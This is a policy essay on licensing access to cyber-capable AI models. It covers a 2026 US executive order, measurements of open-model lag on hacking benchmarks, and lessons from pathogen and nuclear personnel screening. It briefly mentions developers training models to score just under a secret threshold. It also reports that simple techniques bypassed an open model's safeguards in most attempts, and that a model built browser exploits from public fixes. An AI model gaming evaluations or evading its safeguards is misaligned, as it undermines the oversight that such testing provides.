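Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a test instead of a definition to decide which AI models it covers. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, giving officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. Participating developers may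 give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars officials from reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

Unlike a list, a test can catch a model that nobody had thought to name. But a laboratory manager can look up a pathogen on a list, whereas an AI developer has to ask the NSA whether a model is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, sets no deadline for the government's answer, and lets developers see assessments only "as appropriate". *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, from the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. Being classed as a covered frontier model could also have mandatory consequences,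 since WSGR Data Advisor considers such models strong candidates for export controls.

One reason to keep the benchmark secret is that developers could train a model to score just under a published threshold. Another is that the test tasks might reveal real flaws. Neither applies to the program's rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this distinction to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, and saw no good reason to hide how the program works. The White House finalized its voluntary framework in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

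Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended briefings or heard about them. Their accounts, in Axios' *Scoop*, suggest that it narrows the order considerably. The order itself refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones, but the framework reportedly covers only closed models that are among the most capable and pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define those last two conditions. It also reportedly rules out any reading that would restrict open models once their developers have released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption.

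Mitchell reports that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open models later. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. Outsiders still did not know for certain which models the framework covered by mid-October, when Conner (2026) reviewed it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*.

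The framework is unpublished, so the reasons for the exemption can only be inferred. The order's procedure relies on the developer controlling the model and giving it first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to everyone else. Early access means nothing once anyone can download the weights. Several of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for a review by the NSA. Lobbying may also have played a part. Mitchell notes that the chief executive of Nvidia, a leading US developer of open models, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing, though that doesn't show the meeting affected the exemption.

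The practical argument applies only after a developer has published the weights. Open models often spend days or weeks as hosted services first. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities. So a review before the weights are public is possible if the developer cooperates. An exemption for open models also lets a US developer avoid review by publishing the weights.

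### If open models catch up anyway

The exemption raises a larger objection, that licensing closed models is futile. If anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the licensed one, turning down an applicant stops only people who were willing to apply. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models have closed the gap enough to be extremely useful for attacks. The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

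In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and also had them attack simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. An attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

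Building exploits was harder for the open models than finding flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covers a test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% at detecting vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, but only 54.4% against 78.0% on the exploit-building test.

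Later measurements of the lag were similar. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest open model did about as well as the closed Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the earlier ones. Moonshot had published its model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

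Closed models kept improving in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Open models therefore catch up with a given closed model in roughly four to seven months, but they still trail the best closed models. The objection is right that a license only keeps a level of capability out of general circulation for about half a year.

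Anthropic researchers answer this objection in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), arguing that half a year is useful if defenders get to work first. Limited release let trusted defenders search critical software for flaws before attackers had comparable models. By their account that period is over, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also rated the model highly. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

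The head start lasted less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Its value depends on how many flaws people fixed, not how many they found. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that finding flaws faster gives attackers more openings if the organizations running the software cannot keep up with the fixes. Many of the organizations that most need help also lack the money and expertise to use the strongest models, and Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

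A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tests this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose code is public. Mozilla, its developer, publishes fixes before users receive them. In that interval, GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. It was allowed 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

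The experiment only partly reflects real attacks. The researchers spent more than $100,000, some of it on a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, and similar attempts on Chrome failed. Even so, a defender's head start on a flaw can end when the fix becomes public, which may be days before any user has it. Licensing cannot extend that head start, but software makers can shorten the gap before users get a fix by keeping it private until it is ready to ship.

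Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the head start mattered much. In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, since little had changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous about it. The quiet September is weak evidence about April, however, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos to find and fix flaws. The lack of disasters could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked.

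Licensing also burdens defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, the platform's staff asked US models for help investigating, but the safeguards blocked them. They used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once an open model can do the same work, a license requirement does much less to stop attackers, but defenders still have to apply. Even then, safeguards on the closed model deny attackers a convenient tool, and its logs may expose those who try to use it.

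A licensor should therefore expect to move the boundary often. If a fixed threshold were reviewed every two years, as the select agent list is, open models would pass it well before the next review at the current lag, probably within seven months. The executive order tells officials to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, so they could raise the threshold several times a year, although outsiders could not see whether they had. OpenAI already does something similar. Its basic defensive license reduces refusals on older models but not on the newest ones.

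## Excluding people by rule

A licensor can refuse some applicants by rule. It lists disqualifying facts, checks each applicant against records, and rejects anyone who matches, without judging their character or the value of their work. The US government has screened people for access to select agents this way since 2003. AI developers also check the identity of individual applicants, but they have far fewer records to compare it with.

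### The FBI's check, step by step

The institution's responsible official, the employee who answers to the government for its compliance, first adds the person to the institution's registration, and should do so only if the person has a legitimate need to handle the material. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture then gives the person an identifying number to enter on an FBI form. Applicants also give their name and address on the form, with details of criminal charges, drug use, immigration status, mental health history and military discharge. The responsible official reviews and signs the form, and the institution sends it to an FBI unit in West Virginia with two fingerprint cards.

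According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts compare a person's fingerprints with the FBI's own files, Defense Department and Homeland Security records, and Canadian police data. They also search by name for warrants, court records, refused gun purchases, veterans' mental health records and entries on the no-fly list, and check classified FBI databases to see whether the person is under investigation. The FBI reports whether the person meets any ground for refusal, and CDC or the Department of Agriculture grants or denies access.

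Approval now lasts at most three years, down from five, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, and a person approved at one institution can start at another without a new check. Between renewals, the FBI receives an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. It also enrolls every foreign-born applicant in a service that reports later matches in Homeland Security's fingerprint system.

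### The grounds for refusal

US law calls people on the main list "restricted persons". A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the 2001 PATRIOT Act set out eight categories and Congress extended the list in 2004. The 2002 Bioterrorism Act added three grounds for exclusion based on suspicion, in separate health and agriculture statutes.

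| Ground | Law | Must officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| Convicted of such a crime | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| Fugitive from justice | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| Unlawful user of a controlled substance | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| In the United States illegally | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| "Adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
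| National of a country the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless a permanent US resident | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| Dishonorably discharged from the US armed forces | PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes |
| Acts for the government of a listed country | 2004 amendment | Yes |
| Member of a terrorist organization, or acts for one | 2004 amendment | Yes |
| Reasonably suspected of a federal terrorism crime | Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | No, but they may |
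| Reasonably suspected of knowing involvement with a terrorist or other violent organization | Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | No, but they may |
| Reasonably suspected of being an agent of a foreign power | Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | No, but they may |

Some of these rules have odd results. Anyone who has used marijuana in the past year is restricted, even if state law allows it, because federal law still prohibits it. Anyone who has been involuntarily committed to a mental institution is also restricted, no matter how long ago it happened.

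In its 2024 report, the latest as of July 2026, the Federal Select Agent Program listed 8,902 active assessments and 18 people denied access. From the program's start to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments. The ratio was almost the same at the end of 2004, when the FBI had restricted 72 people in 12,982 assessments.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) breaks down those first 72 cases. Felony convictions accounted for 53 and illegal immigration status for seven. One person was restricted as an agent of a foreign power, and nobody was restricted on terrorism grounds. These numbers don't measure how many dangerous people the check keeps out, because applicants can read the questions beforehand and those who expect to fail may never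 apply.

### What the check catches and misses

The FBI check's main achievement was to screen everyone with access to select agents to the same minimum standard. Before the 2002 law, fewer than half of US laboratories ran background checks on these staff. About 80% of research institutes and commercial laboratories did, compared with under 20% of state and university ones. In 2003 the Defense Department asked to exempt about 400 employees who already held security clearances, and officials refused because the law allowed no such exemption.

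Screening by rule is also fairly quick. By mid-2004 the FBI routinely finished its checks within 45 days. Because the grounds for refusal are matters of record, a refused applicant can dispute specific facts. Of the first 72 restricted people, 20 appealed and six won. Appellants now have 180 days to write to the program with the facts they dispute, and they stay restricted while they wait for a decision.

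An appeal doesn't help someone whose record is accurate but old. *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (National Research Council, 2009) proposed that officials also consider circumstances, such as how long ago an offense took place. Without that change, a conviction at 19 can still exclude a person at 60, unless a state expunges it.

A similar rule in computer security would exclude some good defenders who broke the law early on. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, pleaded guilty two years later to US charges over malware from earlier in his career. A felony bar copied from the pathogen rules would deny him a license indefinitely.

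The FBI's check searches many databases but leaves out much of what a top-secret clearance investigation covers, as the inspector general's comparison of the two shows. Clearance investigators interview the applicant, the spouse and references, verify past jobs and look at credit reports. The FBI's analysts do none of this, though they search several databases that clearance investigators do not routinely use. They can establish that a person has no disqualifying record, but most people who later do something terrible have no such record either. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, presumably had none.

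Motive sometimes comes out in conversation. As Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*, Larry Wayne Harris, the buyer in the 1995 plague case, had ties to a white supremacist group and passed the supplier's account check with a false letterhead. The supplier's staff grew suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about slow delivery and described his planned experiments. A modern check might have turned up the group if an agency already suspected Harris, but nobody would have learned about the experiments from a database.

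The problem of scientists changing after they are approved is partly solved. The FBI now receives arrest notices, so it can learn that an approved scientist has been charged with assault without waiting for a renewal, but it gets no notice when a scientist becomes bitter, frightened or deeply in debt.

### What the rules cost legitimate research

In a 2010 PNAS paper, Dias and colleagues examined how select agent research changed after the 2001 and 2002 laws. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, along with the researchers and institutions involved, and compared the number of papers with the amount of federal funding. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover. Morse gives the main figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

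| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, although the rules did not apply to them. If whatever raised their cost raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers by the same proportion, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The anthrax increase is still large, but the Ebola increase is much less alarming than the headline figure.

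The rest of the study was more encouraging. Annual publications rose, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. Coauthorship between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in work that did not require possessing live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should matter least.

Morse, who worked at CDC, objected that the rules alone could not explain the increase in cost. The study did not consider the type of research, the price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities had also been moving more of their researchers' salaries onto grants. Morse was not neutral, because he had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework in 1996. The control group partly addresses his point about salaries, since *Klebsiella*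 researchers draw salaries too, but it doesn't address the others. Funding for anthrax also rose sharply after the 2001 letters, and money spent on new buildings or on developing a vaccine produces few papers. The laws probably did make the research more expensive, but the study can't show by how much.

Little of the extra cost seems to come from excluding people. The researchers Grant interviewed for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* complained mostly about paperwork. Elizabeth Casman, who led the PNAS study, said scientists had to record precise volumes even when they moved samples between containers in the same laboratory. Others had spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, and respondents rated the security risk assessment the most effective part of the rules.

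Waiting for approval is a more serious burden. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army institute, told Grant that it took about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By the time of the interview, new staff needed six to nine months just to enter a containment laboratory. But that wait included psychological and medical testing as well as background checks, and the Army adds requirements of its own.

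Research that never happens is harder to measure. The NSABB (2009), a federal biosecurity advisory board, warned that overly burdensome security could deter responsible scientists from working on select agents. Berger (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for Opportunity Cost Analysis*, found no general framework for estimating such losses. AI developers are better placed to measure these losses, since they could count the applicants who give up halfway and ask them why.

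### Identity checks for individual AI users

The FBI establishes who an applicant is, then searches for that person in criminal, immigration and intelligence files. Anthropic and OpenAI do only the first step when they check an individual's identity, and a private company cannot search most of those files. A convicted fraudster with a genuine passport would probably pass a developer's ID check. The two companies also vet people separately, so someone rejected by one can try the other, whereas a single FBI finding applies at every registered institution.

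Applicants for AI access also know less about the grounds for refusal than scientists seeking access to select agents, who can read all of them before applying. OpenAI tells people who fail Daybreak verification to review its requirements, but its support staff cannot override or explain a result, and the company offers no retries or appeals.

Such a system can exclude people by mistake. On August 19, 2026, users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's basic defensive tier, found that their access had disappeared and that the verification page treated them as new applicants. They reported this in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, where OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. Several users then reported that the new verification failed, including one who said the identity check itself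 had succeeded. Others were locked out after three attempts.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described losing access after more than a month of approved use. Support staff confirmed that the technical issue was responsible and told the user to reapply. The system then found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. These accounts come from people annoyed enough to post, and OpenAI did not say how many users the issue had affected or how many had failed to regain access.

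OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts, but it did not make clear what the mistake was. The flaw may have let in people who did not qualify, whom OpenAI then removed deliberately, or it may have cut off people who did qualify. OpenAI also reviews reapplications under its current requirements, so some users may have met the old standard and failed a newer one. The affected users could not tell which of these had happened to them, so they could not argue that the result was wrong.

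The FBI avoids some false exclusions by doing slow work that an automated check skips. A database may show a criminal charge without the outcome, so analysts obtain the court file. They also find out whether a stay in a mental hospital was voluntary, because only commitment excludes an applicant. In 2005 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that collecting all the information for one application could take two weeks to six months. A developer that promises answers in days cannot do much of this work, so it needs a person who can correct the errors afterwards.

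The early years of the FBI's program also show a better way to handle a licensor's failure. Only 11% of applications had arrived by the April 2003 submission deadline, and 41% of those that eventually came in had missing or unusable data. The FBI then halved the unit's staff just before the November deadline for full compliance, leaving 3,855 cases undecided. Officials amended the rules to allow provisional access for people who had submitted complete applications. Only the 908 applicants with incomplete paperwork had to stop work.

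OpenAI could have done something similar by leaving access on for a few weeks while users verified again. Any unqualified people the flaw had admitted would have kept their access longer. For a tier limited to defensive work, on accounts with no sign of misuse, that risk seems smaller than the harm of cutting off working defenders without notice. The number of mistakes will also increase as these programs grow. If 100,000 people apply and the check wrongly rejects 1% of them, someone will need to review a thousand cases.

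### Exclusion by nationality

The only nationalities the select agent rules bar are those of countries on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors, such as Iran and North Korea, and permanent US residents from those countries are exempt. Scientists from other countries can work with anthrax if they pass the check and are in the United States with a valid immigration status. The US government imposed a much broader exclusion in June 2026, when it ordered that foreign nationals be barred from two Anthropic models.

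One argument for excluding foreigners is that the FBI knows less about them. Canada is the only foreign country whose police records appear on the FBI's list of searches, so a clean result is weak evidence about someone who arrived last year from elsewhere. Governments can also pressure their citizens abroad, through legal orders or through relatives at home. Someone pressured this way may have had no bad intentions when applying, and their record would not reveal the danger. Nationality is also easy for a licensor to check on a passport.

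But the gap in the records depends on where people have lived, not their citizenship. The records of an American who has spent twenty years overseas have the same gap, and a foreigner who came to the United States as a child has as full a file as any citizen. The exemption for permanent residents only partly corrects for this. A foreign intelligence service can also get around a nationality rule by recruiting an American. Harris and Ivins, whose cases are the best known of those that shaped the pathogen rules, were both Americans.

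The rule also harms the country that imposes it. Keith argued that some of the post-2001 laws replaced universities' judgment with that of law enforcement and strained an international campus. Other governments may also adopt similar restrictions. Hensley told Grant that foreign laws modeled on the American ones had made partners hesitant to share virus samples. After nine months of trying, Hensley's laboratory still did not have the strain that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Those laws restricted materials, but restrictions on people could provoke a similar response.

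A nationality rule would do more harm for hosted AI models than for pathogens. Applicants for access to select agents must be physically in the United States, which is reasonable when the material is in an American laboratory. But software maintainers live all over the world, and when a programmer in Germany fixes a flaw in a widely used open-source program, American users receive the patch too. Excluded foreigners can also use open-weight models, so the rule would hinder attackers less than it appears to.

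Another objection to excluding people by birthplace is that it is unfair. Most grounds on the list concern something the applicant did or is doing, but nobody chooses where they are born, and good conduct can't make up for it. An appeal on the facts can't help an applicant whose birthplace is recorded correctly.

A rule aimed at state control would fit the danger better than one based on nationality. Since 2004, US law has barred anyone who acts for the government of a listed country or takes direction from it, whatever passport they hold. State control is much harder to establish than nationality because it takes evidence about the particular person, and often secret intelligence. The FBI has some of that evidence, but an AI developer has almost none. Without the government's help, a developer can mostly look at the applicant's employer, including who owns it and which governments can give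 it orders.

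## Judging whether an approved person remains reliable

The FBI's check relies on records, so it misses changes that leave none, such as an approved scientist starting to drink or coming to hate the laboratory's director. To guard against insiders, who misuse access they were properly granted, nuclear commands and some laboratories keep assessing people after approving them. AI developers leave nearly all of this continuing assessment to their customers.

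### Watching people who handle nuclear weapons

*DOD Instruction 5210.42* (The President and the Bomb) requires members of the US military's personnel reliability program to be US citizens, hold a security clearance and be fully qualified for the job. A certifying official must also judge them dependable and mentally alert before they start. Investigators repeat the background investigation every five years, and people in some command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs.

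Between investigations, the certifying official and others have to observe each member's behavior frequently. The official, usually a commander or senior officer in the same unit, hears from supervisors, coworkers and military doctors and can also ask the member directly.

Suspension is for problems that may be temporary. A technician who starts taking a strong painkiller can stop handling weapons for two weeks and then return. Decertification removes someone from the program, although the Department of the Navy (2016) also provides for reinstatement. In the mid-1970s, the military decertified about 5,000 of the program's roughly 120,000 members a year, most often for drug use. Few of those people were traitors. The program mainly identifies people who shouldn't currently be near a warhead, which is much easier than finding a saboteur.

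The program's design gives members a reason to hide the problems that officials most need to know about. Someone who reports a bout of depression, for example, may have to stop the work their career depends on. The program also takes up officers' time. When the Air Force revised its version of the Department of Defense manual, it aimed to simplify the process so that certifying officials could decide more efficiently.

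### What people knew about Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, from 1980 until 2008. The FBI concluded that he mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people and sickened 17 in the fall of 2001. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) draws on thousands of e-mails, prescription records and interviews, but not on Ivins's psychiatric files, which were still under seal. In 2009 a federal judge let the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of nine made up mostly of psychiatrists, read those files. The panel reported in March 2011. Together, the two investigations found a long series of warnings.

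| When | Warning sign | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 1979 | Ivins revealed a dangerous side in treatment | A psychiatrist |
| 2000 | Plans for revenge involving poison | Ivins's psychiatrist, by a later therapist's account |
| 2000–2001 | E-mails describing paranoia and delusional thoughts | Two close colleagues, one of whom had left the institute |
| October 2001 | Behavior like that of a "manic basket case" | A colleague, who wrote this in an e-mail |
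| Early 2002 | Obsessive behavior that had lasted for decades | A fellow researcher from the 1970s, who told the FBI |
| 2007–2008 | Visible decline, including a black eye from a drunken fall | Many coworkers |

Ivins concealed some of this history by leaving it off his annual medical forms. But he had signed several waivers of medical privacy, so the Army could have obtained the records, according to the Associated Press's *Panel*. He also named his psychiatrist from 1979 on disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her files.

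Officials missed other chances to intervene. According to Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist who served on the panel, Ivins put question marks next to questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on clearance forms, and nobody followed up (Gustavson, *NTI Seminar*). Therapists sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials did not read them because of their "length and illegibility".

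The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, more than two years after the former fellow researcher had described him to the FBI as unstable. It did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. An Army fact sheet quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* describes continuous evaluation, under which a supervisor who noticed unusual stress could suspend an employee's entry to the laboratories. Treatment by outside doctors could also lead to a loss of access. These powers depended on a supervisor noticing a problem and being willing to act. Coworkers knew Ivins as a harmless eccentric who juggled at children's parties and wrote funny poems for departing staff, and the panel blamed their failure to speak up on complacency.

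The criminal investigation may also have prolonged Ivins's access. By 2005 government scientists had linked anthrax from his laboratory to the letters, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Despite his demons, Ivins remained in high-security lab*. Agents relied on covert methods until the fall of 2007, and taking away a suspect's anthrax would have alerted him. The Army withdrew Ivins's access to the strain used in the letters in November 2007, after the FBI searched his home. He kept some laboratory access until March 2008, when he lost it for failing to report a laboratory accident immediately.

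The panel concluded that Ivins's history, had officials known it, would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance and therefore from any access to anthrax. It recommended that the military require medical waivers and train investigators to pursue signs of mental illness. The training would help more than the waivers, since Ivins had already signed waivers and nobody used them. Tougher medical rules could also deter people from seeking help. In July 2000 Ivins wrote to a colleague about his fear of becoming dangerous and took comfort in having sought help. A scientist with the same fear might not see a psychiatrist if the Army had a reputation for removing people who did.

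### Doubts about Ivins's guilt

The Justice Department based its case on opportunity as well as psychology. Investigators matched the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing but at no other time, and he could not explain why. The department says it ruled out everyone else who had access to the flask.

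In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the biological, physical and chemical evidence and concluded that it could not by itself establish where the spores came from. *New Standard for Justice* (2011), an emptywheel blog post critical of the case, quotes that conclusion and the committee's finding that the flask was not the immediate source of the letter material. If the spores descended from the flask, someone must have grown at least one more batch. The spores in the New York letters also differed physically from those sent to Washington.

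None of this clears Ivins. The Justice Department had itself called the flask the parent material, and the committee did not weigh the late nights or the e-mails. But the department also wrote that investigators had "conclusively determined" the link to the flask, and the committee's findings don't support the word "conclusively".

The argument that nobody else could have done it also has gaps. Security reviews described in PBS's *Secret Reports* found that the institute's personnel lists included dozens of former employees, new staff worked with deadly germs before their background checks, and stocks were poorly controlled. These lapses make it harder to be sure who could have reached the flask.

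The psychiatric panel's findings are weaker evidence of guilt than they may appear. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel, according to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. The Hospitalist published a warning that experts who play two such roles risk bias, and that readers may mistake distasteful behavior for guilt. The panel never claimed that bioterrorists fit a profile, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes.

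From a program designer's point of view, officials failed by not reading Ivins's file, whether or not he mailed the anthrax letters. If he did, a working reliability program could have saved five lives. If he didn't, it would have removed an innocent and highly skilled vaccine researcher, and the real attacker would still have had anthrax.

### The advice against a national program

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) how to ensure that people with access to select agents were reliable. One option was to require something like the nuclear program in every laboratory, with medical and psychological evaluations, polygraphs, drug tests and credit checks. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a formal national program.

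Part of its reasoning was that most select agents, unlike warheads, occur in nature, so even perfect control of laboratory staff would leave other sources open. That is true, but a germ found in soil is hard to turn into a weapon. When investigators asked a leading anthrax researcher who else could have made spores as pure as those in the letters, the researcher could name only about 12 people, though the list was admittedly incomplete. Nearly all the people able to misuse natural anthrax on that scale may already work in laboratories.

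The board's stronger arguments were about the program's effects on research. Nuclear weapons work was secret from the start and its staff were used to scrutiny, whereas biologists mostly do unclassified work, often at universities that share materials freely. The board feared that talented young scientists would choose fields with fewer intrusions and that laboratories would move abroad. It also thought that isolating select agent researchers from other scientists might make an insider attack more likely.

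The board found little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous people. It also argued that institutions already screened their staff well, since fewer than 1% of applicants failed the FBI's check. This inference is weak because so few rejections could just as well mean that the check was too lenient, as the National Research Council's committee observed in the chapter *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* of its 2009 study.

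The board judged from history that the insider risk was small, but it had not been briefed on what the anthrax investigation revealed about personnel reliability. The panel's findings about unread letters and unused waivers came two years later. The risk also depends on how much harm an insider could do. The anthrax letters put 10,000 people on antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail center in Washington stayed closed for 26 months. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp disagrees with the board and argues that microbiologists should face the same kind of scrutiny as nuclear scientists.

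### Why screening for rare people fails

The board's doubts about testing have a mathematical basis. Suppose 10,000 people, slightly more than the number with FBI approval for select agents in 2024, have access to something dangerous, and one of them will steal it. A screen that detects 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag about 500 innocent people and probably the thief too. Anyone it flags has roughly one chance in 560 of being the thief.

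The result depends heavily on some assumptions and hardly at all on others.

| People to be found, among 10,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Others wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person is one of those sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 560 |
| 1 | 99% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 510 |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 100 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 57 |
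| 500 | 90% | 5% | 475 | 1 in 2 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% barely helps, because the innocent people flagged still far outnumber the thief. Cutting false alarms helps a great deal. The last row shows why the nuclear program can work. When officials use the same screen to look for the 5% of people who are drinking heavily or in a crisis, about half of those flagged have the problem.

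With real tests, reducing one of the two kinds of error increases the other. The National Research Council's 2009 committee gave the example of a polygraph used on 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test fails 1,598 loyal employees if it is set to catch eight of the spies, and it lets eight spies pass if it is set to fail only about 40 loyal employees.

Psychological tests do no better at finding insiders. Integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past conduct, predict theft and other misconduct at work fairly well. But researchers have not checked whether they predict the rarer offenses that matter for national security. Clinical personality tests detect mental disorders, but studies have found no more mental illness among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. The committee also warned that managers who trust a test may relax other precautions.

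Repeating a poor screen makes matters worse. If a laboratory tests everyone once a year and the errors fall at random, about 40% of innocent staff will fail at least once in ten years. Combining different kinds of evidence works better. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate).

In the first example the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the screen multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5, or 18, to about 1 to 560. A second sign, equally informative and independent of the first, brings them to about 1 to 31, and a third to about 1 to 1.7, or better than one chance in three. Requiring all three signs would catch the thief only 73% of the time but would flag just one or two innocent people. Independent signs are hard to find. An unexplained night in the laboratory is a different kind of evidence from a questionnaire about mood, but an interview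 about mood mostly measures the same thing.

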